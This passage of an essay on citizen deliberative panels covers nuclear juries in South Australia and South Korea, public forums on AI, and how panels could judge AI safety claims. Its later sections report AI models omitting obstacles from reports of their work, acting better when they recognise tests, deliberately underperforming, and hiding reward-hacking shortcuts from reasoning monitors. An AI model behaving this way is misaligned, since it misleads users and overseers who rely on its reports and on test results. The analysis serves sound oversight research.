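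Kim also reported that supporters of finishing had led from the first of the four surveys and that their lead had grown each time, with the largest gains among people in their twenties and thirties. That doesn't prove the arguments changed many minds, because the final question made undecided members choose. If a panel starts with 40 per cent in favour, 30 per cent against and 30 per cent undecided, and the undecided then split in the same proportion as the rest, the lead grows from 10 points to about 14 without anyone changing sides.

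The government hadn't originally meant to ask about the country's energy policy, but the commission added a question because the industry had made it part of the argument. On this question, however, 53.2 per cent of members wanted to reduce nuclear power, 35.5 per cent wanted to keep it at its current level and 9.7 per cent wanted to expand it. At least one member in eight must therefore have voted both to finish these reactors and to rely less on nuclear power (59.5 + 53.2 − 100 = 12.7 per cent).

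When asked what should accompany a decision to finish, 33 per cent chose stricter safety standards, 27.6 per cent more investment in renewable energy and 25.3 per cent a quick solution for spent fuel. Answering in their own words, 74 members called for an end to corruption in the industry and more openness about its management, and 59 wanted protection or compensation for local residents.

Moon accepted the recommendation two days later. World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision* quotes him asking supporters of his election pledge to accept it too. He kept his policy of building no further reactors. The pro-construction delegation (2017) thanked the members for their wise judgement but regretted the unverified data and the limits on expert participation. Greenpeace and some residents continued a lawsuit against the construction permit and lost in the Supreme Court,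 as Baek reported in *Final Defeat at the Supreme Court in Lawsuit to Cancel Approval*.

### Why one panel said no and the other yes

The two panels differed in so many ways that nobody can isolate one cause.

| | South Australia | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to start a new kind of business | Whether to finish a project already under way |
| Effect of a "no" | Nothing changes | The state abandons 1.6 trillion won of work |
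| What the government seemed to want | To go ahead | To stop |
| Main written case | A royal commission's report | A chapter from each side |
| Promise to members | A public response | To respect the recommendation |

The choice each panel faced probably explains much of the difference between their verdicts. An Australian who was unsure could vote no and leave the state as it was, but an unsure Korean had no such safe option, because stopping construction meant paying compensation and finding the electricity elsewhere. Finishing a partly built plant also costs less than building a new one, which is a reason to continue even though the money already spent is not. The Koreans' two answers fit this explanation, since many of them disliked nuclear power in general but still didn't want to scrap these reactors.

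The economic case was also weaker in Australia. No country was running a commercial store for other countries' high-level waste, so jurors had no market price to check the forecast income against. Korea had been running its own reactors since 1978, so both sides there could argue from known costs.

Concern about safety doesn't easily explain why the two verdicts differed. The Korean members rated safety 6.7 out of 7 in importance, above a stable electricity supply (6.33) and the environment (6.29), yet a majority of them voted to build.

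Self-selection doesn't explain much either. World Nuclear News' *Facts alone do not convince South Australians* objects that the Australian jury was weighted towards people who had opted in, but so was the Korean panel. Only the Koreans corrected for existing opinion, but Carson estimates that only about 5 per cent of the Australian jurors arrived with strong views, roughly the share in the wider population. That would be 16 or 17 people, far too few to produce a two-thirds majority by themselves.

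The president's promise to do what the panel recommended can't explain why the verdicts went in opposite directions, but it may have affected how hard members worked, because a careless vote could become policy. An Australian juror could reasonably see the report as a message to the government, and a blunt refusal would make that message clear.

Trust probably mattered as much as the question did. Both panels voted against what their governments seemed to want. In Australia the government had commissioned the case for the waste store, was running the public consultation and had convened the jury. A juror who heard something favourable about the plan could easily suspect that the government had arranged it. A member of the Korean panel had much less reason to suspect this of the case for the reactors, because the president who set up the process had campaigned against them.

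### Distrust as a reason for a verdict

Carson's review shows how the Australian jurors' suspicion grew. The foundation had advised the government not to promote a particular outcome, but the agency in charge distributed one-sided material across the state. Jurors arrived feeling that the government was pushing the plan on them, and some showed the leaflets to facilitators as proof that the government had already decided. Weatherill told them in person that it had not, but they found the leaflets more convincing.

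The first day made things worse because the speakers spent their time defending how the royal commission had worked, after activists had attacked its integrity. They didn't properly explain to the jurors that the state would build a stadium-sized concrete bunker several hundred metres underground, or how much radiation would reach the surface.

What they did next is defensible. A government that wants a project will present an attractive forecast whether or not the project is sound, so the forecast is weak evidence. Suppose the government would forecast a profit 95 per cent of the time if the store would make money, and 80 per cent of the time if it wouldn't. A juror who began with even odds should then raise the chance of a profit only to 54 per cent (0.95 ÷ 1.75), which is a poor basis for accepting waste that will stay dangerous for many thousands of years.

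The risk also depended on whether the government could be trusted, because the state would have had to oversee the store for generations, report leaks and pay for repairs. A juror who thought it had misled the public about the plan had some reason to expect it to do the same about an accident. Carson also argues that the report contained insights, tied to evidence, that had not come out of the royal commission, a parliamentary inquiry or 40,000 online comments. She had an interest in saying this because she worked for the organisers, but she criticises them freely elsewhere.

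The case against the jurors starts from the same calculation. Distrust of a source should return listeners to roughly what they believed before, but it doesn't make the claim false. In the example, the chance of a profit never falls below 50 per cent. The jurors were asked about circumstances, so those who doubted the forecast could have made an independent one a condition of going further. Rejecting the plan "under any circumstances" ruled it out even if later evidence turned out to be excellent.

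Some of the distrust also had no basis. A rumour spread that Belgiorno-Nettis stood to gain from the nuclear plan through a family company's energy interests. The company had invested in solar power, which would have given it more reason to want a no vote, and it had left that business in 2014. The foundation decided not to correct the rumour, and Carson is still unsure whether that was right. Late in the process, a group of jurors began wearing red dots on their name tags to show that they would vote no. The organisers received about 30 comments from jurors who felt intimidated. Haydon Manning, an expert witness and long-standing supporter of citizens' forums, turned against this one in InDaily's *Inside the chaos and bias of the citizens jury* (2016).

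The defence is stronger on the economics, where the jurors had found a real weakness and the proposer had to make the case. It is weaker on the absolute refusal, at least for jurors whose only objection was poor evidence, but many had other objections. A juror who thought Aboriginal consent was essential and had been refused could vote no without judging the forecasts, and better figures wouldn't have changed that. The majority's report combined all these grounds, so nobody can tell how many jurors would have changed their votes if the figures had been better.

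The Koreans had reason to distrust their nuclear industry as well, as the 74 comments about corruption show. But the majority responded by setting conditions instead of refusing. They may have found this easier because the industry's opponents had written a chapter of the sourcebook and could answer the industry's experts on the spot. The citizens also had a separate question where they could ask for safeguards.

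### What this means for a developer's claims

On an AI panel, the developer would be in the Australian government's position, since it would supply most of the alignment evidence and also run the system afterwards. Members who doubted its honesty would need to decide whether they distrusted the test results, the company's future conduct or both. An outside evaluator could help with doubts about the results by repeating some of the tests, but this would do little to address doubts about future conduct, which call for continuing inspection or penalties.

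The Australian experience suggests that neither the developer nor a government promoting the product should sponsor the panel. If a company advertised the safety of its new model while the panel was sitting, members could treat the advertising as the Australians treated the leaflets. The Korean commission dealt with this by asking the operator and the state institutes to stop campaigning, but the industry said the process also restricted its experts. An AI panel would need a narrower rule that limited publicity and left the developer's researchers free to testify.

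Copying the Korean sourcebook would be harder. Opponents of the reactors could write a serious chapter because much about nuclear power is public. Critics of an AI model would need access to unpublished test records, and probably to the model, to write one. The experts who checked the numbers would need the same access, because a percentage can match the developer's spreadsheet and still come from a badly designed test.

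Organisers could also word the question so that distrustful members don't have to answer with a flat no. Members could first say whether the evidence establishes the developer's claim, then list what would change their minds, and finally say what should happen in the meantime. A regulator would learn much more from "We don't believe this yet, and here is what we would need to see" than from a refusal, and a developer would find it harder to dismiss the panel as prejudiced.

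The nuclear industry is much easier to judge than the AI industry. Nuclear engineers can measure radiation, test materials and calculate how heat moves through a reactor by methods that both supporters and opponents largely accept. They also have a record of failures, and Korean members could consider the Fukushima disaster of 2011 and nearly 200 accidents at their own country's plants. An AI model might also behave better when it detects that it is being tested, a problem that doesn't arise when inspecting a reactor vessel.

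The waste store was less familiar than the reactors, since it depended on an untried business and on institutions lasting for centuries. In that respect, the Australian jury is the closer precedent for an AI panel. But the Australian jurors could have asked a geologist how water moves through a particular rock and expected an answer that other geologists could check. Alignment specialists don't yet agree which measurements would show that a model is safe, so a panel could remove every reason to distrust the developer and still be unable to tell whether the developer's safety claim was true.

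## What citizen panels on AI have decided so far

Citizens in more than a dozen countries have served on panels about AI, but the panels considered easier questions than whether a model is aligned. Most panels said what they wanted from AI or on what conditions they would accept it. None examined the safety evidence for a particular frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems).

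The main panels are listed below, roughly from the most technical question to the least. An AI agent is a system that plans and acts on a user's behalf.

| Panel | Members | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Two British juries, 2019 | 36 | Which of three AI systems is best for a given decision, such as diagnosing a stroke? |
| Australian jury, 2023 | 28 | When, if ever, should health services use AI to detect or diagnose disease? |
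| US poll, October 2025 | 254 | How should the law treat algorithms that make decisions about people? |
| Industry forum, November 2025 | 503 | How should people use AI agents, and with what safeguards? |
| Meta's three AI forums, 2023 to 2025 | About 2,760 | How should chatbots, agents and AI glasses behave? |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 | What principles should a model follow? |

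The Swiss assembly in Lausanne, which proposed national policies, would come near the middle.

### Two British juries and three AI systems

In February 2019, two juries of 18 people, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, each spent five days considering whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes the decisions less accurate. A health research centre and the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates the use of personal data in Britain, commissioned the juries (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021, *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*).

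The jurors compared three imaginary systems. System A was less accurate than a human expert, but people could trace its reasoning from start to finish. System B matched the expert's accuracy and showed which factors mattered, though not how. System C was more accurate than the expert but gave no explanation. After hearing witnesses and talking in small groups, the jurors voted anonymously on which system to use in each of four situations.

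| Decision | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 (86%) |
| Matching donor kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 (92%) |
| Choosing job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 (25%) |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 (22%) |

In the health scenarios, most jurors thought a correct answer mattered far more than knowing how the system reached it. One group said of the kidney patients, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won." Jurors wanted more explanation for job applicants, who could use it to do better next time, and for offenders, who might need to challenge a biased decision.

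The organisers set the accuracy levels to give the jurors clear choices, and these levels did not necessarily match the performance of real systems. Nobody asked the jurors to check whether System C really was more accurate, and they had no way to do so. Their votes therefore show what people value when the facts are already settled.

Explanations also help people check the facts. If a hospital claims that its system outperforms doctors, an expert who could follow the system's reasoning might discover that it relies on a quirk of the test images and would fail on new patients. The fixed accuracy levels removed this reason for wanting an explanation. The 33 votes for an unexplained kidney-matching system therefore don't show that people would accept an unexplained AI model whose safety results were in dispute.

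Some jurors questioned the accuracy levels anyway. One doubted that AI could judge something as abstract as a person's potential to reoffend, and another thought the criminal justice data were so subjective that accuracy mattered less. Some jurors may therefore have voted against System C because they doubted its accuracy rather than because they wanted explanations.

The contrast between health and the other settings is also less certain than it looks. The health witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney, who had an obvious interest in accuracy. The recruitment witnesses worked for recruitment agencies, so jurors didn't hear from a rejected applicant. Of the 36 jurors, 32 had answered an advertisement on a job website, so many had probably looked for work recently and may have cared more than most people about why employers turn applicants down.

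Both juries had the same materials and witnesses, so comparing them gives some idea of how much a verdict depends on who the jurors are. They voted similarly in three of the four scenarios, but on recruitment, 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose System B, while the Manchester jurors split equally among the three systems. If jurors had voted independently, chance would produce a gap that large about 2 per cent of the time in any one scenario. The discussion in Coventry may have drawn jurors towards a compromise that won less support in Manchester.

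The juries had some influence. The Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, drew on the findings in guidance where they advise organisations to consider the context when explaining AI decisions. The regulator had commissioned the juries while it needed an answer, which probably helped.

### An Australian jury and its evaluation

The Australian jury of March and April 2023 had a harder task, because its members depended on expert witnesses to learn what AI could do for patients and what harm it might cause. The organisers chose the jurors by the usual two-stage lottery, starting with 6,000 households. They spent 15 days learning and talking online, then met in Sydney for three days to write recommendations. Each juror put in at least 24 hours and received $1,015.

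Frost, Aquino and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods*, used this jury to test a new evaluation method, the Citizens' Jury Rigour and Improvement framework (C-JuRI). It turns the OECD's general guidelines for such panels into 77 specific items, which evaluators check against juror questionnaires, transcripts of the jurors' discussions, and the organisers' documents. One item is whether the transcripts show jurors giving reasons for their views.

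The evaluators found evidence that the jury met 67 of the 77 items, although they saw room for improvement on 11 of those. Another six items depended on questions added to the questionnaire too late to ask the jurors, and one didn't apply. The transcripts showed jurors discussing the evidence, weighing trade-offs and considering each other's views. But nearly a third of the jurors felt short of time, and three thought that some people had less chance to speak than others. Few policymakers had been involved, which reduced the jury's chances of influencing policy.

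The jury failed three items. The organisers hadn't published the names of everyone who influenced its design, hadn't told jurors who chose the evidence, and hadn't required the people who chose it to declare their conflicts of interest publicly. These would be serious failures on a panel judging an AI developer's claims, since members would need to know whether people with ties to the developer had chosen the evidence. Yet C-JuRI gives each of these items the same weight as whether jurors found it easy to open the online meeting links, so a panel could get a high total score despite failing the items that matter most.

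The evaluation also relied heavily on the evaluators' judgement. They could find passages in which jurors used the evidence, but they couldn't tell whether every juror had done so, or whether the jury had missed evidence that should have changed its mind. Three of the four evaluators had helped to run the jury. The fourth, whom the others invited for an independent view, worked at the same research centre. The evaluators were frank about the failures, but an outside team might have found more.

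The share of jurors who felt knowledgeable about AI rose from 11 to 86 per cent. This large increase in confidence does not measure how much they learned.

Another tool, the Deliberative Reason Index, gives a group's reasoning a single score. Frost and colleagues say the score depends on whether members give relevant reasons, acknowledge other arguments and appeal to shared considerations. They didn't calculate it for this jury. Neither the index nor C-JuRI would necessarily show that a panel had trusted a faulty alignment test.

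### Panels on AI law and policy

Questions about legal duties require less technical knowledge than questions about diagnosis. In October 2025, James Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford held a Deliberative Poll on proposals from Colorado's Consumer AI Act. The act covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions, but not generative AI such as chatbots, according to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. Participants discussed AI in workplaces, health care and housing, consumer rights, and the legal responsibilities of companies that build or use these systems.

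People can answer many such questions without inspecting an algorithm. They can decide whether a landlord should have to explain why software rejected a tenant without knowing how the software works. The same is true of some questions about frontier AI, such as who should pay if a model causes damage.

The poll had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The Colorado group was so small that only a large difference between it and other Americans would be meaningful. The same lab's list of *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* includes a poll in Taiwan on using AI to improve the integrity of information.

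Governments can also use policy panels to win support for what they already plan to do. In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, Petit and Oleart (2026) criticise a panel on AI on these grounds. They observed the panel, which Belgium convened in 2024 while it held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, and an earlier one on virtual worlds organised by the European Commission. The members of the Belgian panel met in Brussels over three weekends between February and April.

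They use "citizenwashing" to mean creating the illusion that citizens have shaped a policy without seriously considering what those citizens say. They argue that the framing and procedure of both panels steered members towards existing EU policy, which in their view big technology companies had heavily influenced. The organisers introduced members to the technology with demonstrations like those at a trade show. They also tried AI transcription in some of the working groups on AI, where members saw it fail. The panels' conclusions largely agreed with the EU's policy of investing in new technology and partnering with private companies.

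This agreement is weak evidence of manipulation. Members who had heard a balanced case might also have favoured investment, and Petit and Oleart accept that a panel can legitimately agree with the government. The demonstrations are a better reason for suspicion, because they affected what members knew before they deliberated.

The nuclear panels in South Australia and South Korea show that citizens can resist a government's preference, but both panels were asked questions that allowed them to do so. A panel asked how Europe should benefit from AI can't easily answer that a certain system should stay off the market. The sponsor of a panel on AI safety would need to make rejecting a system one of the possible answers.

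### Polls on chatbots, agents and AI glasses

The largest exercises have dealt with how AI products should behave. In October 2023, Meta and the Stanford lab brought together 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States for a weekend of online discussion about chatbots. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) compared the participants with 1,108 people who answered the same surveys but took no part in the discussions.

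Participants considered 38 proposals on questions such as whether chatbots should be allowed to cause offence or act as romantic partners. An observer from Democracy Technologies watched one group discuss the romance question, on which an AI engineer would have no special authority. The first speaker had no objection as long as users knew they were talking to a machine. Another found the idea creepy but said it might be a less harmful alternative to prostitution.

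Comparing participants with the control group gives an estimate of how much the forum itself changed their views. American participants' average support for letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user fell by 0.97 points on a scale from 0 to 10. It fell by 0.37 points in the control group, so the forum accounts for only about 0.6 points of the change.

That was the forum's largest effect on American opinion. Chang and colleagues made the same comparison for 36 proposals in each country. The change among participants differed significantly from the control group's on 11 proposals in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States. At the usual 5 per cent level, chance alone would produce about two such differences in each country. The forum therefore had little effect on most American opinions. Chang and colleagues reasonably reply that an opinion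 is still worth knowing if people keep it after hearing the arguments against it.

At a second AI forum, in October 2024, about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed AI agents. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, most participants wanted control over what an agent remembered about them. They were less comfortable with agents completing tasks on their own if users couldn't see what the agents were doing.

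In November 2025, 319 Americans discussed AI glasses, which can record and interpret what the wearer sees. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports that support for glasses that record only when the wearer tells them to rose from 72.5 to 85.5 per cent. Opposition to glasses that decide on their own what to record rose from 54.7 to 72.7 per cent, while support for them fell only from 18.2 to 16.0 per cent. Most of the new opponents had therefore probably been undecided beforehand, so, as in South Korea, people formed opinions more often than they changed sides.

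The forums also tested what people had learned. These are the percentages of American participants who answered correctly:

| Subject of the question | Year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| What "frontier AI" means | 2025 | 51.2% | 78.7% |
| What it means when AI "hallucinates" | 2023 | 34.0% | 49.6% |
| What it means when AI "hallucinates" | 2025 | 38.4% | 55.0% |
| How chatbots work | 2023 | 29.5% | 37.3% |
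| How AI models learn | 2025 | 40.0% | 47.2% |
| What data language models use | 2023 | 19.5% | 24.4% |
| What data language models use | 2025 | 12.0% | 13.4% |

People learned definitions fairly well, such as the definition of a hallucination as false or nonsensical output. They learned much less about how the systems work, even though the 2023 briefing contained every answer and 56.5 per cent of the 2025 participants used a chatbot that answered questions about the briefing. The question about data may have been unusually hard. Only 13.4 per cent of answers to it were correct, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that the question had several right answers or a very tempting wrong one.

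People's views on AI glasses are still just as valuable, because they can decide whether a stranger may film them without knowing how a model learns. Not knowing this would be a bigger problem on a panel about alignment. For example, a witness might argue that a model recognises its safety tests because its training data described similar ones. Members who didn't know what the model had learned from would struggle to judge that argument. A panel that met over several weekends would have more time to learn, but its organisers should test members' knowledge rather than ask how knowledgeable they feel.

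### When AI companies sponsor the discussion

Meta makes chatbots and AI glasses, so it had an interest in what its forums concluded. It chose four countries with many Meta users for the 2023 forum, which is reasonable for a company that wants to know what its customers think. The choice of proposals affects the result more than the choice of countries. Participants in the 2025 forum could say when AI glasses should record and who should make the rules, but the published proposals did not include keeping the glasses off the market.

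After the forums, more participants also thought AI had a positive impact on their lives. The share rose in all ten national samples from 2023 to 2025, by between 1.1 percentage points in South Africa and 11.8 in Turkey. These figures cover only the participants, so some of the rise might have happened without the forums.

Support for AI also rose in the Australian jury and the Swiss assembly, which universities organised, so Meta's involvement may not explain the change. Learning about AI may be enough to make people less worried, or organisers of every kind, most of whom work with AI or study it, may tend to present it favourably.

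Meta's forums had some protection against bias. The Stanford lab guided their design, and an outside committee checked the briefing materials. Some of the published results were also unfavourable to Meta. The share of participants who thought AI glasses would help them do what they needed to do at work fell from 39.9 to 35.8 per cent after discussion. Only 15.2 per cent wanted companies to decide how people could use the glasses in private. A fifth of participants agreed that the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence their group's opinions, but that platform was Stanford's own AI-assisted software.

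Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) describes a forum that Meta shared with Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft in November 2025. The 503 participants, from India and the United States, supported using agents for repetitive or low-risk tasks but were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to risky uses if agents protected their privacy and asked for approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask about their culture instead of guessing it from their language or location.

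Sharing a forum makes it harder for one company to steer the result towards its own product. But all six companies presumably benefit if the public accepts AI agents, so they have little reason to correct a bias in that direction. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that advised the group of companies (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*), was also among the organisations that checked the briefing for balance (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *People Shaping AI*). It may have done both jobs fairly, but a reviewer that hadn't advised the companies would have been easier to trust.

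Companies can also interpret the results to suit themselves. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said that participants' views underscored the importance of the company's "key focus areas" of security, privacy and safeguards. Participants wanted safeguards, but they might not have found Cohere's adequate. Meta's summary describes what participants preferred but doesn't mention any product decision that followed. It would have been easier to see whether the forum changed anything if its remit had included a promise to answer each recommendation.

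Company sponsorship would do more damage to a panel on alignment than to one on whether people mind being filmed. People know their own feelings about being filmed better than a company does, so it can't easily mislead them about those. Members judging the developer's own safety tests would have no such first-hand knowledge to protect them.

### Collecting values for a model

Some exercises ask the public for principles that a developer can build into its models. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* describes a 2023 project, Collective Constitutional AI, in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project gathered 1,000 people to draft a constitution, a written set of principles for an AI model.

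A developer can learn from such a project what the public wants a model to do, but not whether the model does it. Suppose nearly everyone agrees that a model should admit its mistakes, and the developer trains it on that principle. The model might still hide a mistake when it expects nobody to notice. The people who wrote the principle would have no better way of knowing this than anyone else, and the developer would be misusing their support if it cited it as proof of alignment.

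The public's principles could still give a panel a standard for judging evidence. Participants in the industry forum, for example, wanted agents to ask for approval before completing risky actions. Testers could give an agent 1,000 purchases to make and count how often it paid without asking. A panel could then consider whether the failure rate was acceptable and whether the agent might have behaved differently because it recognised the test.

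## Which parts of an AI safety claim a citizen panel can judge

Anyone who accepts the claim "This model is safe enough to release" accepts at least five narrower claims: that the tests measured what matters, that the model would behave the same way when nobody was testing it, that the testers were independent, that the company followed its own rules, and that the remaining risk is acceptable. A single vote on the whole claim would not show which of these a panel's members doubted. If the panel judged them separately, it could decide some largely by itself but would need specialists for others.

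| Part of the claim | What members can decide | What they must take from witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| The tests measured what matters | Which harms matter, and whether the tasks resemble real use | Whether the scoring was accurate and the results would repeat |
| The model behaves the same when nobody tests it | Whether the company has answered the objection | Almost everything else |
| The testers were independent | Whether payment, choice of tests or limits on publishing compromised them | Whether they had enough access to find a fault |
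| The company followed its rules | Whether the record matches the rule, and whether the rule is clear enough to break | What the technical terms mean, and which danger level the model reached |
| The remaining risk is acceptable | How much risk to accept, and for what benefit | How large the risk is |

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, makes a good trial case because its results are mixed. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the model scored about the same as its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces. In two tests, however, it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. Mowshowitz (2026), in a critical review of the system card titled *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, wrote that the model also showed more signs of evaluation awareness.

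### What the tests measured

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra gives unauthorised payments, lost data and ways round a security control as examples of improper actions in workplace tests. Panel members could help a good deal in judging such tests. Forty people chosen by lottery would probably include some who had worked in shops, clinics and offices, and they might notice that a simulated office was unrealistic because the instructions were clear and nobody was in a hurry. Panel members could also say which mistakes would do the most damage, and AI researchers have no special authority on questions such as how bad it is to pay the wrong employee.

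A citizen panel can also judge how much the omitted obstacles matter. Suppose a manager asks the model to check four contracts, and one file is missing. The model checks the other three and reports that the contracts are in order. The manager now relies on a check that never happened, even though the model hasn't deleted or stolen anything. Whether more omissions are acceptable in exchange for fewer improper actions is partly a question of values, and people who read every report closely may answer it differently from people who delegate because they have no time.

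OpenAI also said that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. A panel member with no knowledge of computer science could ask whether people who use the model outside Codex get the same instructions.

Members would need more help with the numbers. OpenAI ran a simulation of GPT-6 Astra with more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks and reported roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That could mean Astra was flagged on about one task in 2,700 (20 flags, down from 40) or one in 27 (2,000 flags, down from 4,000). OpenAI has also reported that its recent models are harder to monitor, so the fall in flags could be partly due to worse detection.

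A company can also choose which of several accurate scores to publish. In a disclaimer in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI explained that each score was the highest the model had reached at any effort setting, which controls how much work it puts into an answer (Fortune, 2026). Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune that the system card didn't always properly explain how OpenAI had run the tests. The highest score is the right one for judging a dangerous ability, because an attacker would use the best setting, but a panel judging good behaviour would want the score from the worst setting that people use. Members could easily understand this distinction, but they would need a witness to tell them which score they had been given.

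### How the model behaves when nobody tests it

A panel is least able to judge this part of the claim. Evaluation awareness can make a new version of a model look safer than the last one even if it behaves no better in ordinary use.

Suppose a model acts improperly in 1 per cent of the tests it recognises and 4 per cent of those it doesn't. If the old version recognises 30 per cent of tests, its overall rate is 3.1 per cent (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 4). If the new version recognises 60 per cent and is otherwise identical, its rate is 2.2 per cent. The company could truthfully report that improper actions had fallen by 29 per cent, although customers would see no improvement. OpenAI's results don't show that this happened with GPT-6.2 Astra. But the company reported fewer improper actions and more signs of awareness, and those two results alone can't rule it out.

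Some tests are especially easy to misread. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, includes a honeypot test, in which testers give the model very hard security problems and leave a forbidden shortcut to the answer nearby. A dishonest model that recognises the bait will leave the shortcut alone, just as an honest model would.

A model that recognises it is being tested could also hide a dangerous ability, for example by deliberately answering questions about biological weapons badly. The assessment of chemical and biological risks in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

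Specialists don't dispute that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested, weakens safety evidence. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI discusses how it limits the company's alignment results. Specialists disagree about how much they can still learn from the evidence. Mowshowitz expects safety tests to become more misleading over time, so he regards similar scores on a newer model as a sign that developers are losing ground. He also thinks future Astra models will always recognise tests unless OpenAI changes course.

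A panel couldn't settle that argument by voting, because its members would all depend on the same doubtful tests. The panel could report that the company had not shown how the model behaves when it detects no sign of a test, and that the critics had not shown that it behaves worse in that situation.

### A figure that fell for the wrong reason

Google published an unusually clear example of a misleading safety figure in October 2026. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to this written reasoning. A shortcut is a way of scoring well without doing the task properly, such as changing a test so that a faulty program passes it.

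Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. The model had learned, at least in part, to stop mentioning them. A panel that saw only the first figure would probably conclude that the model had become more honest.

A careful member would also ask whether the 11.2 and 36.4 per cent are shares of all shortcuts or of all tasks. If they are shares of all shortcuts, and the model took 1,000 before the penalty, then 888 were open and 112 silent. A 61 per cent fall in open shortcuts leaves about 346. These are 63.6 per cent of the new total, which is therefore about 545, including 198 silent ones. The total has fallen by about 45 per cent, but silent shortcuts have risen by 77 per cent. If the figures are shares of all tasks, silent shortcuts have more than tripled, and the total could easily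 have risen.

Members could follow this arithmetic with a facilitator's help, but they would be much less likely to think to ask for the second figure if nobody had mentioned it. Dragan and Popa volunteered it to explain why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, but a company could have published the 61 per cent alone without lying. For each improvement, a panel could usefully ask which other figure would have got worse if the improvement had a bad cause.

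### The testers and the company's rules

Panel members are better placed to judge whether testers were independent, because they know from ordinary life how payment and dependence affect people. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) from SecureBio, an outside group that assessed the model for biological misuse, gives them relevant evidence. The group received access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

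SecureBio tested an early variant with OpenAI's separate safety filters switched off and found that it rarely refused a set of requests for help in evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. Variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so those safeguards already covered the weakness SecureBio found.

This is good evidence that the outside testing was useful, because SecureBio found a fault and the company acted on it. A panel could ask who paid for the work and whether OpenAI could have stopped SecureBio from publishing. It would need another specialist to say whether 18 days were enough. Members would also have to remember that SecureBio studied biological misuse, so its report can't confirm the workplace results. If a company describes a model as "independently tested", people could easily think that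 outsiders had checked everything.

A panel could judge whether a company followed its own rules by comparing the text with the company's conduct, as a jury does with a contract. OpenAI's rules, the Preparedness Framework, define danger levels called High and Critical. According to the system card, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical risks. It was also the first model OpenAI had released publicly with a High rating for AI self-improvement. Panel members would depend on witnesses to know whether these ratings were right. They could then read what the framework requires at each level and ask for proof that the company had done it.

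Panel members could also judge whether a rule is specific enough to break. A company can hardly break a promise to "apply strong safeguards", unlike a promise not to release a model until outsiders have tested the final version.

Because the company wrote the rules, the panel would still need to ask whether they were adequate, even if the company had followed them perfectly. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for admitting that the model had reached the self-improvement threshold, but doubts that the company's extra monitoring and alignment checks would be enough when it mattered most. A panel should therefore report separately on compliance and adequacy, with specialists helping it judge adequacy.

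### Three questions for the witnesses

A panel that had heard this evidence could ask the OpenAI researcher in charge of the workplace tests, "How often did the model act improperly when it showed no sign of recognising the test?" If that rate had also fallen, greater awareness of being tested would be unlikely to explain the whole improvement, although the model might recognise some tests without showing it. If the rate had fallen only in tests the model recognised, the improvement would be weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use. If nobody had separated the two groups of tests, the panel could write that the company had not established this part of its claim.

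A SecureBio tester could also tell members whether the repaired model refused requests that OpenAI had never seen. If it did, that would suggest OpenAI had fixed a general weakness, but if it didn't, that would mean the model had learned to pass one particular test. If SecureBio hadn't tried such requests, members would know only that the original ones no longer worked.

The executive who approved the release should have to answer a third question: "What result would have stopped you, and when did you write that down?" Members could compare a rule dated before the tests with the results. If the company wrote its rule afterwards, or had none, "the model met our standards" would mean only that the company was satisfied with the results.

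Panel members could interpret all of these answers without understanding how a neural network works. They would still have to trust the witness about the facts, so a second person with access to the same records should confirm them. Even if every answer were as reassuring as possible, the panel would still have to decide whether the remaining risk was worth taking.

### How much risk to accept

Citizens have the strongest claim to decide how much risk is acceptable. An AI researcher may know far more than a bus driver about the chance that a model will cause an accident, but no more about how much danger the bus driver should have to bear, or for what benefit. The harm could also fall on people who never chose to use the model.

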